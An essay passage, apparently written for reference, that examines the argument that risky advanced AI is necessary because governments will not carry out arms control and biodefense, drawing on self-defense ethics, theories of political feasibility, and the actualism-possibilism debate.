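# Political feasibility and the claim that risky AI is necessary

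## The argument that risky AI is the only achievable protection

Some people accept that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future, but still argue that building it is necessary. They think that nothing else will protect humanity from other grave dangers, chiefly engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Treaties and public health programs might have provided that protection, but in their view governments have shown that they will not use them.

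The argument is part of a wider debate about how to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One approach, the AI route, is to build advanced AI, which is itself risky, and use it against the other dangers, for instance to counter new bioweapons or to help states avoid war. The other, the political route, is to lower the same dangers through arms control, biodefense and similar public measures, without first building such AI. Biodefense protects against natural, accidental and deliberate epidemics through surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment, clean air and stockpiles. Defenders of the AI route can grant that the political route would work if governments took it, but they deny that it is feasible. Feasibility here means whether, or to what extent, anyone can bring it about.

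### The necessity condition

Philosophers writing about self-defense have worked out most of the ideas this argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a victim who can stop a would-be killer either by killing him or by breaking his arm. Killing him would be wrong because breaking his arm is enough, even though lethal force is proportionate to a threat to the victim's life. This is an instance of the necessity condition, which allows a person to impose a harm or a risk for a good end only if no acceptable, less harmful way of reaching that end is available. The option set is the set of actions compared in judging whether the condition is met.

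Proportionality is a separate test from necessity, and it requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm. Suppose Angela is about to slap Victoria, who can stop her only with a flamethrower. Using the flamethrower passes the test of necessity, but it would still be seriously wrong, because a slap is too minor a harm to justify killing someone. Showing that the AI route is necessary therefore does not establish that it is permissible.

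The argument depends on what counts as an "available" alternative. An expert could knock the attacker out harmlessly with a karate chop, but a victim who knows no karate cannot, so other force may still be necessary even though the blow is physically possible. Defenders of the AI route want to treat arms control the same way, as physically possible but unavailable.

The people whom AI would endanger also differ from an attacker, who on a common view has lost his right not to be harmed. AI puts everybody at risk, and nearly all of them threaten no one. Harming such people requires a "lesser-evil" justification. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Because the workman keeps his right not to be killed, the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many philosophers think he is owed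 compensation. By this standard, a slight fall in total risk would not justify endangering people with AI, and compensation would be of little use after an extinction. The parallel is imperfect because the workman gains nothing from his own death, whereas the people whom AI endangers would also share in its protection.

Philosophers also disagree about which alternatives count in judging whether a harm is necessary. The usual assumption is that a necessity test compares only different ways of saving the same victims from the same threat. A variant of the trolley case challenges this. A bystander can save five people by killing a workman, or save a different five by turning another trolley onto an empty track, but has time for only one of the two. Killing the workman seems wrong, even though turning the other trolley would not save the first five. If that is right, risky AI should be compared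 with any safer policy that would lower existential risk by as much, whether or not that policy targets pandemics or nuclear war in particular.

### The argument in steps

With these ideas in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are serious dangers to humanity. (Empirical)
2. Arms control and biodefense could reduce these dangers, but governments will not carry them out on the scale required. (Empirical)
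3. A measure that nobody will carry out is no real alternative. (Moral)
4. Advanced AI would reduce the dangers. (Empirical)
5. So the risk that comes with advanced AI is necessary. (Conclusion)

The empirical steps are estimates and forecasts that evidence about weapons, governments or AI systems could overturn. Step 3 instead sets what may count as an alternative when people judge necessity, and evidence about treaties could not settle that. The karate case makes this step appealing but is only partly similar. The untrained victim cannot deliver the blow however hard he tries, while a government that declines to stockpile vaccines could usually have bought them. A person could accept every forecast in the list and still deny that refusal removes an option in the way that inability does. Step 3 depends on what makes a political measure feasible, which philosophers dispute.

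The list also omits a premise. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if there are no options besides the two routes. Narrower AI systems, other protective technologies, and the same AI built ten years later must all fail to provide protection too. The last option is easy to overlook, but showing that humanity eventually needs advanced AI would not show that it needs to accept the present level of risk.

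### Versions of the argument

One version of the argument, which circulates in online debate about existential risk, starts from the danger of nuclear war. Financial, ecological and diplomatic crises may not threaten humanity by themselves, but each makes war more likely, and a war between nuclear powers can escalate. Its proponents see two ways out. Trade, education and ties between national elites might slowly make war pointless, or some technology might end the danger outright. The first seemed achievable for about twenty-five years after the Cold War, but then power in Russia and China became more concentrated in individual leaders, and Russia invaded Ukraine. They conclude that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons, and that a superhuman AI with no national interest might govern better. They add that anyone who would ban AI should propose an alternative.

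The challenge is partly fair, because a critic who lists only the dangers of AI has not compared it with the alternatives. But this version of the argument also lists other technologies that might limit the damage from a nuclear war, including missile shields, dispersed manufacturing and artificial food for a nuclear winter. AI could speed up their development, but none obviously requires a superhuman AI. If they would work, AI is not the only protection. The historical evidence is also weak support for such a broad conclusion. Ten bad years after twenty-five better ones show that progress towards peace can reverse, but they do not show that it cannot resume.

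Another version of the argument rests on two personal estimates. The first is about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world. The second is a better than even chance that, within a hundred years, a world without AI suffers either human extinction, most likely through synthetic biology, or steep economic and political decline. A society can recover from decline, so the second estimate may include much less existential risk than the first.

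The two numbers also do not justify haste. Spread evenly over a century, a 50 percent risk comes to about 0.7 percent a year, so a five-year pause would carry a risk of roughly 3.4 percent. On these figures, the pause would reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 20 percent to below about 17. A person who expects little good from a future without AI can therefore consistently favor a short, well-designed pause, and some people with this view do favor one.

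Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, gave a more careful version in an interview with the online magazine UnHerd in late 2023. He would like AI to arrive "before some radical biotech revolution". If advanced synthetic biology comes first, humanity has to survive that, then perhaps molecular nanotechnology, and then AI. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to handle the other two, so humanity would face one great risk instead of three.

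Suppose, for illustration, that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all three is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so building AI first is better if early AI carries a risk below 27 percent. If regulation and biodefense halve the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology, survival on the slower path rises to about 81 percent, and the tolerable risk from early AI falls to about 19 percent. The case for putting AI first thus depends on how much governments will do about the other dangers. Bostrom stated a preference about order, which is weaker than the claim that AI is the only protection. He also said that people need time to prepare for AI and that concern about it should be slightly greater than it then was, and he did not say that governments would do nothing about the other dangers.

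### Surgery for a fatal condition

A later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), likens developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. An operation may kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains years of better life. The disease stands mainly for ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day.

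The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that people have on average 40 years left without it, and that if all goes well, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. The limit is this high mostly because the assumed life expectancy is so long. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

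Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest after a delay of

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or with no delay at all if this comes out negative. An initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months. At 50 percent, with the same rate of progress, the best delay is a little over nine years. So even in a model that tolerates very high risks, the option of building the same thing later can change the answer.

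The paper resembles the necessity argument in weighing a dangerous remedy against a bad baseline, but it is not a full instance of it. Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work, so he does not ask which policy would minimize existential risk. Nearly all the gain in his simple model comes from defeating aging. Perfect arms control and perfect biodefense would add little to the 40 years, so the political route hardly competes with AI. The verdict could reverse if future generations were included. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 how even very long delays can be best from that standpoint if they lower existential risk. He also says that the ideal timing may not be achievable and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

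*Full speed ahead!*, a critical 2026 essay by Olle Häggström, finds this last disclaimer inadequate. Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and calls the disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer that he was merely calculating what one standpoint implies. This may be a fair complaint about research priorities, but it does not point to an error in the calculation. Häggström's objection about consent is stronger. A heart patient decides about her own body, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss asking them. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and proposes instead the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of the surgery comparison could answer that delay is also imposed on people who never agreed to it, some of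 whom will die waiting. That is true, but it makes the decision a public one, so the comparison to a single patient weighing her own chances no longer fits.

### Needed and unstoppable

People often confuse the claim that only AI would protect humanity with the claim that nobody can stop AI from being built. Only the first implies that AI is needed, since AI could be unstoppable without being necessary. Both claims draw on the same pessimism about governments. If states cannot agree to control pathogens, the thought goes, they will not agree to control computer chips either, especially as better hardware and cheaper training make a ban harder to enforce.

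The two claims could justify different things. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, nobody can choose a world without it, so its power to prevent pandemics is no longer a reason to choose it. A company might still defend its own work by saying that it would build AI more safely than its rivals, but that defense compares developers and doesn't depend on the threat of engineered pandemics. The claim that AI is needed matters most if people could choose not to build it. Bostrom's worry in the UnHerd interview that stigma might lead to a permanent ban makes sense only if AI can be stopped. Someone who says both that a ban is impossible and that it would be a tragedy has to decide which claim their argument depends on.

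The most direct reply is to accept the argument's pessimism about political cooperation and apply it to step 4, the premise that advanced AI would reduce the other dangers. AI would do so only if it were reasonably safe, and making it safe may itself require cooperation. Rivals may need to hold back until tests are finished, governments may need to be able to check on one another, and voters may need to accept delay. The political route is supposed to fail because of coordination failure, in which parties who would all gain from acting together do not do so. If governments and companies cannot cooperate on vaccines and warheads, critics ask why they would do so on a technology that could bring its owners wealth and military power. A defender of the AI route then has to show that safe AI needs less cooperation than arms control and biodefense do, or a kind that is easier to get.

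## When a political measure counts as achievable

Step 3 of the argument is that a measure nobody will carry out is no real alternative. This claim is more plausible under some philosophers' definitions of feasibility than under others. The definitions differ most on cases where people could act but do not want to, which is the usual complaint about governments.

Two invented cases make the definitions easier to compare. In the biodefense case, a government has a tested plan for disease surveillance, vaccine production and stockpiles of protective equipment. It has the money, staff and legal powers to carry out the plan, but its leaders leave the plan out of the budget every year because few voters ask for it. In the warhead case, two rival nuclear powers could each dismantle half their warheads under inspection. Their diplomats meet regularly and know what a treaty would have to contain,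 but each government suspects the other would cheat, and neither will sign.

### Possible, likely or affordable

On the loosest definition, a measure is feasible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. This test avoids discarding good options too early, but it counts far too many things as feasible. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, points out that no law of nature stops Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific state, from resolving the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on its own. Zofia Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, adapts another example, in which somebody has a heart attack at the home of a person with no medical training. The host might, by extraordinary luck, perform successful open-heart surgery, but doing so is not feasible for her.

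Under a much stricter definition, a measure is feasible only if it is likely to happen. People often seem to mean this when they dismiss a treaty as unrealistic. But something can be feasible and still unlikely. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the debate, Southwood gives the example of Australia invading Tuvalu, which is feasible but almost certain not to happen.

Other philosophers call a measure feasible if people can achieve it without undue cost. This fits the complaint that completely open borders, for example, would place too great a burden on a country. Southwood objects that high cost does not make an option inappropriate to consider, because it may still be the best option if all the others have higher costs. The definition also fits poorly with the necessity argument, because the necessity condition already requires an alternative to be acceptable, and including costs in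 feasibility as well counts them twice.

### Unwillingness and inability

Stemplowska retells an example from the political philosopher David Estlund. A lecturer is so opposed to dancing like a chicken in front of her students that nobody could persuade her to do it. The chance that she will dance is close to zero because she is unwilling, but she is obviously able to.

This matters morally because many people think that nobody can have a duty to do what is infeasible. Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, denies that firm unwillingness makes an act infeasible, because that would let stubborn people "off the moral hook". So people's unwillingness to do something does not by itself cancel their duty to do it. If the leaders in the biodefense case ought to fund the program, their lack of interest does not change that.

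The usual reply is that a plan which ignores unwillingness is useless as advice. A hospital that buys no masks because the government ought to stockpile them has planned badly, even if the government does have that duty. Philip Pettit, whom Southwood quotes, compares political theories that make infeasible demands to "manuals for how God ought to have ordained the order of things". Lawford-Smith also accepts that it would be foolish to rely on someone to act well if we have no influence over him and no reason to expect it.

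Southwood suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. People use claims about what someone ought to do both to decide what to do and to criticize those who fail to do it. An infeasible demand doesn't help anyone decide, but it may still support criticism, especially of people who made it infeasible. For example, someone who burns a borrowed book cannot return it, but its owner can still complain. The necessity argument is advice about what to do, so its defenders can blame governments for neglecting biodefense and still ask how to protect people if the neglect continues.

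### Success if someone tries

Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed in 2007 that an action is feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (2012), David Wiens retells their motivating example of a father who is too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game. He probably won't go, but he would almost certainly get there if he tried, so going is feasible. The untrained surgeon would probably fail however hard she tried, so the operation isn't feasible. On this account, the biodefense program is clearly feasible.

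People who cannot bring themselves to try are a problem for the account. Southwood imagines that the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning among harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the account, even though there is no prospect that he will try.

Groups raise a different problem. If everyone in the world who can touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, but there is no way to get them all to try. Stemplowska points out that if feasibility is judged by whether people would succeed if they tried, universal kindness is a more feasible route to world peace than reform of United Nations peacekeeping. The warhead treaty also looks easy if we assume that both governments are trying, but most of the difficulty is in getting them to try.

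Wiens makes this into a general objection. When people call a measure infeasible, they are often thinking of the obstacles that keep anyone from trying. In 2012 Nigeria's president said that an African free trade area was not feasible by 2017, and Wiens thinks it very plausible that he had a lack of political will in mind. An account that assumes everyone tries leaves out such obstacles. Its defenders do this on purpose, so that reluctance cannot cancel a duty. Wiens answers that we should work out what feasibility is before deciding what role it can play in moral arguments.

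### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) use a yes-or-no test and a graded test of feasibility. The yes-or-no test concerns hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible. Lawford-Smith counts logic and the laws of nature among these, along with limits that hold only for a time or for a particular agent. A construction project cannot exceed the absolute limit of its budget, and a person who knows only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese today. The graded test concerns soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture. These make success less likely, but people can work around them or weaken them over time.

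An outcome *O* passes the yes-or-no test if *P*(*O* | *A*) > 0 for at least one action *A* open to a given agent. Its degree of feasibility is *P*(*O* | *A*\*), where *A*\* is the action that makes *O* most likely. The formula assumes that the agent chooses the action, so her own reluctance does not lower the result, but other people's reluctance does, because it is one of the soft constraints on her success.

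This makes a large difference in the warhead case. Suppose that the best offer one rival can make has a 20 percent chance of persuading the other, and that the cuts go through 90 percent of the time once both agree. The degree of feasibility is then 18 percent (0.2 × 0.9) for the rival making the offer, but it would be 90 percent for a joint body able to decide for both states, even with the same weapons and inspectors. However, Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for making decisions together, so the higher figure does not apply to two rivals who could agree but have no such procedure.

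She also thinks the yes-or-no test should have only a small role, because a test weak enough to avoid discarding good proposals will rule out few proposals. The graded result is more useful, but it is only one consideration among several, so a treaty with a low chance of success may be worth pursuing if it would do enough good.

Wiens doubts that a probability of success is the right thing to measure. A roulette player who bets on black has a 47.4 percent chance of doubling her money, and one who bets on a dozen numbers has a 31.6 percent chance of tripling it. On the graded test, doubling the money is more feasible. Wiens thinks that feasibility is not at issue here, since neither player can influence the ball. He would instead measure how much a project strains people's resources. His measure could rank a treaty proposal that needs few resources but will probably fail above a large vaccine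 stockpile that is expensive but almost sure to succeed. The graded test would rank the stockpile higher.

### Political will as a resource

Wiens compares feasibility to a budget. A shopper with $100 can buy three $5 items, four $10 items and three $15 items, but not five of each. Political projects draw on a wider stock of resources, including money, technology, institutions and people's motivation. People can convert some of these resources into others, for instance by paying for incentives that make people willing to cooperate. An outcome is feasible if people could get from their present stock to one that would enable them to bring it about.

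The available political support must also be enough for all the requirements together. A government might be able to win enough support for biodefense or for a warhead treaty, but not for both in the same few years.

On this account, present unwillingness is an obstacle to feasibility, but not necessarily a permanent one. In the biodefense case, the leaders lack the will, so the program is feasible only if someone could create that will with the means at hand. Campaigners might persuade voters, or officials might attach the program to a bill that the leaders already want. If no one could create the will, the program is infeasible even though the government could easily pay for it.

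Wiens also warns that people's commitments can narrow their idea of what is feasible. He cites a former Indian civil servant who said it was not feasible for India to do more about climate change at that stage because its growth would suffer. Wiens reads this as taking economic growth as given. Ministers who say they cannot afford biodefense may similarly mean that they have the resources but choose to spend them on other priorities.

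Southwood finds two problems with Wiens's account. It explains motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated, but a capacity is nearly as hard to define as feasibility. It also counts flukes as feasible. A person with ordinary means could win ten lotteries in a day, but hardly anyone would call that feasible. In later work, Wiens treats passing the resource test as necessary but not sufficient for feasibility, which avoids the second problem but leaves the definition incomplete.

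### Incentives and joint decisions

Stemplowska uses incentives to distinguish people who are unwilling to try from people who are unable to. On her account, an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent try and probably succeed. The incentive can be something nobody could offer, such as immortality. Staying awake is infeasible for someone so exhausted that no reward would keep them awake. But murder is still feasible for someone who would refuse any reward for it, if only their moral objection stops them.

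Stemplowska defends this seemingly generous standard by separating how difficult an action is from how unwelcome it is. She thinks feasibility should depend on difficulty. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a passenger is difficult, while kissing a frog is easy but unpleasant. Funding biodefense at the expense of something voters prefer is more like kissing the frog than making the bike ride.

For joint action, each participant needs an incentive and must be able to know what to do. In one hypothetical case, two people are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. Each could press any button, but saving the life is not feasible because neither knows which one the other will press. The rivals in the warhead case can talk, and they know what the cuts involve. If each government would disarm for a large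 enough reward, the cuts are feasible on this account, no matter how unlikely anyone is to offer it.

Southwood thinks this account may give the right answers but cannot explain them. On this account, a terror that no reward can overcome counts as an inability, but an equally firm moral conviction does not. He sees no basis for the difference unless we already know which actions are worth deliberating about. He therefore defines an action as feasible for someone if it is a fitting thing for her to deliberate about, where deliberation aims to settle what she will do through her own decision. An action is infeasible if an insurmountable obstacle prevents her from doing it or deciding to do it, or if her decision would not reliably lead to success. For example, a blindfolded player might hit the bullseye 100 times in a row, but she cannot make that happen by deciding to.

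Being reluctant to do something does not make it infeasible. Southwood is almost certain never to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, which he expects to find dull. Deliberating about it might be silly or even irrational, but reading them is feasible for him because his own decision could settle the matter. The leaders in the biodefense case could likewise settle by their own decision whether to fund the program. A group has to reach a joint decision, so its action is infeasible if disagreement among the members is truly intractable. Southwood suggests that the United States and China may be in this position over the South China Sea. Whether the warhead cuts are feasible therefore depends on whether the rivals' refusal is intractable or only their current position, and a run of failed talks does not show which it is.

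Southwood concedes that his account is "empty" in one sense, because it does not specify how likely success must be or which kinds of possibility matter. He replies that it still has definite results, such as ruling out flukes and actions people cannot bring themselves to perform.

### What the necessity argument needs

The table applies each account to the two cases.

| A measure is feasible if... | Biodefense program | Verified warhead cuts |
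|---|---|---|
| logic and nature allow it | Feasible | Feasible |
| it is likely to happen | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| it has no undue cost | Feasible, if the sacrifice elsewhere is reasonable | Depends on whether the risk of cheating is an undue cost |
| it would probably succeed if tried | Feasible | Feasible, assuming that both governments try |
| no hard constraint prevents it | Feasible | Feasible |
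| soft constraints leave a good chance (a matter of degree) | Highly feasible for the government | Much less feasible for either rival acting alone |
| attainable resources are enough | Feasible only if someone can create the political will | Feasible only if someone can create the will on both sides |
| some incentive would bring it about | Feasible | Feasible |
| it is worth deliberating about | Feasible | Infeasible if the disagreement is intractable |

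A political measure can therefore be infeasible on one account and feasible on another, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The necessity argument needs an account on which a government's unwillingness is enough to make biodefense infeasible. Only the likelihood account gives that result without further evidence, and the chicken dance example is a strong reason to reject that account. Wiens's account could give the same result, but a defender of the AI route would have to show that nobody could create the political will in time, which is much harder than showing that governments have neglected biodefense so far. The necessity argument is stronger against the warhead treaty, where each side's obstacle is partly someone else's refusal.

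A defender could instead ask what is feasible for an AI company or a charity, rather than for the government. The government's reluctance is a soft constraint on these actors, so getting biodefense funded may be barely feasible for a company even though the government could easily fund it. On Lawford-Smith's account, both can be true. Whether other people's refusal removes the political route from the company's options is a further question.

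People can also reject a whole policy after considering only one version of it. Southwood gives the example of someone who judges a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when only a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is infeasible. A minister who calls arms control infeasible may likewise be thinking only of a treaty that keeps foreign inspectors out of military bases.

### Feasible for whom, and by when

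Any claim about feasibility takes some facts as fixed, and there may be no single correct list of those facts. Warhead cuts may be infeasible given the leaders now in office but feasible if new leaders could replace them. If only physics and human nature are fixed, many more agreements become feasible. This is a problem for the many people who dismiss a proposal without further discussion once they judge it infeasible.

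Which facts to hold fixed depends on the decision. A diplomat deciding whether to present a draft treaty next month should take the present leaders as given, but a foundation deciding whether to fund twenty years of research on inspections should not. If warhead cuts are infeasible under those leaders, that may be a good reason for the diplomat to wait without being a reason for the foundation to give up. Both have the same goal, and they can correctly reach different answers about whether it is achievable. Someone who prefers a single definition could reply that the two actions are different and each has its own feasibility, but the diplomat and the foundation would each still need to know whether the goal itself is achievable.

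A claim that a measure is achievable or unachievable is incomplete unless it names an agent. Lawford-Smith observes that Kim Jong-un could easily lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country. Taking in North Korean immigrants is much less feasible for Australia, because it depends on his lifting them. Sometimes it is hard to name an agent. Southwood suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might emerge only as institutions gradually evolve, with no person or group able to bring it about. Definitions that require an agent fit such changes poorly, and some improvements in relations between rival states may be changes of this kind.

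Whether a measure is achievable depends just as much on the date by which it is needed. A government that has no staff for a vaccine program can start training them, much as a person who cannot speak Portuguese today can take a class and speak it later. For the necessity argument, the deadline depends on how soon AI would provide protection and how soon the danger might arrive. If advanced AI would take ten years to make people safer from pandemics, a biodefense program that a government could have running in six years is still an alternative, even if it has no chance in this year's budget.

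## Whether other people's refusal removes an option

Step 3 of the necessity argument removes the political route from the options because governments refuse to take it. Philosophers have long debated a related question about individuals: whether someone deciding what to do now should take into account her own bad choices later. Actualists think what she ought to do now depends partly on what she would in fact freely do later. Possibilists think it depends on the best course she could follow, even if she would not follow it.

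### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets it out in detail. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon give as a job talk. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are:

1. Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, and the student gets a first-rate job offer.
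2. Procrastinate declines, and the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer.
3. Procrastinate agrees but never writes the comments, and the student gets no offer.

Procrastinate is able to write the comments. But if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

Actualists compare what would happen after each choice she could make today. If she agreed, she would not write the comments, which is worse than declining, so they conclude that she ought to decline. Possibilists look for the best series of acts she could perform over her whole life. That series includes agreeing and then writing the comments, so they conclude that she ought to agree. Both sides accept that she can write the comments, but they disagree about whether a course of action that she could complete, but would not, is one of the options that matter morally.

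The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can produce the worst result. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, imagine that Alice has promised to attend her ex-partner's wedding. It would be best if she went and stayed sober. But if she goes, she will drink, drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilism still implies that she ought to go, because she could stay sober. Possibilists usually reply that Alice has an unconditional duty to go and stay sober, and a conditional duty to stay away given that she would drink.

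Actualism has the opposite problem, because people can escape duties through their own vices. Actualism implies that Procrastinate has no duty to help the student, simply because she is disposed to neglect him, while a more reliable colleague in her place would have one. Actualists can even recommend serious wrongs. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists must say that he ought to kill the one, even though he could easily refrain on both days.

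Governments can be in Procrastinate's position too. A government that always lets its vaccine stockpiles expire could argue on actualist grounds that it has no duty to buy any. Possibilists would tell it to buy them, even if the vaccines would expire unused and the money could have bought masks that last.

### Securitism and hybrid views

Securitists try to avoid both problems by counting a course of action as an option for an agent if she could form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. In the original case, nothing Procrastinate could resolve today would get the comments written, so she ought to decline. But suppose she would neglect the paper only because she would agree while already planning to do nothing. If a sincere decision to agree and write would last, she can secure the best outcome, and securitists say she ought to, because she can change her present bad intentions.

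Smith arrived at this kind of view by considering choices that a person makes at the same moment. A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow truck. It would be best for her to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic badly. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems that she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Since she is not going to accelerate, it seems that she should stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck. Smith concluded that an agent should not treat what she is freely doing at that moment as fixed, but should compare complete combinations of her present choices.

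The same reasoning applies to a government that subsidizes risky AI but leaves biodefense out of the same budget. It cannot justify the subsidy by pointing to the missing biodefense program, because it controls both decisions.

Critics object that securitism still excuses people who cannot bind their later selves. It can also produce advice that will later have to be reversed. In an example from the philosopher Jacob Ross, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally. Whatever she decides today, in five years she will kill her child, although she will be able to refrain then. The best she can secure today is the less painful of two ways of killing, so securitists must say today that she ought to kill the child in that way, and on the day itself that she ought not to kill the child at all. An option that an agent cannot secure now may therefore become available to her later.

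Other philosophers keep both answers by giving them different roles. Michael McKinsey proposed several levels of duty. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people, or press none and kill nobody. He presses the button that kills three. Ben's primary duty was to press nothing. Failing that, he had a duty to press the button that kills one, and failing that, the button that kills two. Hybrid views use two kinds of "ought", one for the best the agent could do and another that takes into account how she would actually behave. Hybridists disagree about whether both are moral obligations. Cohen and Timmerman think some version of hybridism is the most plausible position in the debate.

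On a hybrid view, Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she will not write them, she ought to decline. This view fits Southwood's distinction between criticism and advice, but it does not settle which "ought" belongs in the necessity condition.

### Other people's choices

The debate so far concerns an agent's own later choices, but arms control depends largely on other agents, which makes the defender's position stronger in one respect. Procrastinate could write the comments herself, but an AI company cannot fund a national vaccine program by deciding that the legislature should vote for it. Possibilists ask an agent for the best series of acts she could perform herself, and the company cannot perform the legislature's vote.

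Possibilists make the same allowance when they discuss advice. If Procrastinate asks a friend what to do, the friend should apparently tell her to decline, which looks like evidence for actualism. Some possibilists accept that the friend should say this but deny that she ought to decline. The friend also has to do the best he can, and he cannot make her write the comments. Fred Feldman compares the case to that of an ornery child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. Similarly, the friend should take Procrastinate's future neglect into account when advising her, even though it does not excuse her.

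Securitists also rely on this contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of their core intuitions is that we should hold fixed the parts of our own future that we cannot secure, just as we hold other people's futures fixed. Extending this treatment from other people's choices to one's own is the controversial step.

However, an agent who holds other people's choices fixed should take as given how they would respond to each of her possible actions, rather than assume that they will go on as they are. A legislature that ignores biodefense today might fund it if AI companies campaigned for it, in which case those companies have more influence than the present budget suggests.

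The defense also fails when the agent is the one refusing. Someone may say that "we" have to build AI because "we" will never disarm. If "we" means a state, an industry or humanity, the refusal is part of the agent's own conduct. An individual who said the same about herself would at best be in the position of Professor Procrastinate, who predicts his own later failure. If she were refusing now, she could not appeal even to such a prediction. Cohen and Timmerman point out that no side in the debate makes an agent's duty about her next act depend on whether she will perform it.

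Unwillingness does not cancel a duty, even if everyone shares it. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, imagines a man named Bill who asks to be excused because he is too selfish to stop dumping his trash. Other people line up behind him with the same excuse, but even if the line included every human being, no one's excuse would be any stronger. If all governments neglect biodefense, each still has whatever duty it would have had if it were the only one neglecting it.

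Estlund also applies Procrastinate's problem to whole societies. Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but the society would not comply. Then perhaps it should not build them. Estlund calls this requirement not to build "concessive" because it makes allowance for wrongdoing. It arises only because the society violates the requirement to build and comply. A claim that AI is necessary given that governments refuse to cooperate is concessive in the same way. It can be true and important, but it depends on a failure that the governments could end.

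### Slice and Patch

Many groups cannot make decisions, so it is not obvious that they can fail in a duty. Estlund illustrates the problem with a patient who will die painlessly unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonizing. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does.

Slice should not operate, because nobody will close the wound. Patch has nothing to stitch, because nobody will have made an incision. Yet the patient seems to have been wronged. Three plausible claims therefore conflict:

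- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- Nothing is morally wrong unless some agent had a duty to act differently.
- Neither doctor had a duty to act differently.

Estlund gives up the claim that every moral wrong involves an agent who violated a duty. He proposes that there can be a "plural requirement" that Slice operates and Patch stitches. This means that Patch must stitch if Slice operates, Slice must operate if Patch stitches, and it ought to be the case that both do their parts. The third condition is needed because the doctors satisfy the first two if they both go golfing instead. The plural requirement does not apply to either doctor individually, and the pair need not be an agent.

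In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), Robert Goodin proposes a principle that places more responsibility on individuals. Other people's unwillingness excuses someone from doing her part in a joint project only if she would do it if they were willing. If no one is willing, no one can use the others' unwillingness as an excuse. Slice and Patch would each go golfing even if the other were ready to operate, so neither can cite the other's absence.

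It is hard to say what Slice should then have done, since operating alone would have made things worse. One answer is that he should have been ready to operate and should have told Patch so. Estlund doubts that any account that assigns the duty to individual agents can succeed. Goodin's principle is still a useful test of sincerity. A state can cite its rival's refusal as a reason for not halving its warheads only if it would halve them if the rival did the same.

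Projects also differ in how much one party can achieve alone. *Non-Ideal Accessibility* (Lawford-Smith 2013) notes that if someone ought to give away 10 percent of her income but will not, the next best thing is presumably to give 9 percent. But if she has a duty to help others rescue a drowning man, she cannot tell from that duty what to do if they refuse. Much of biodefense resembles giving money, because a government can stockpile half the masks it needs and still protect people. A verified exchange of warhead cuts is more like the rescue, because it requires the other side to take part.

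### Necessity with more than one defender

*Necessity and Other-Defence* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, is closer to the AI case because it is about necessity itself. It covers cases where one person could stop a threat only by doing serious harm, while someone else could stop it with less harm.

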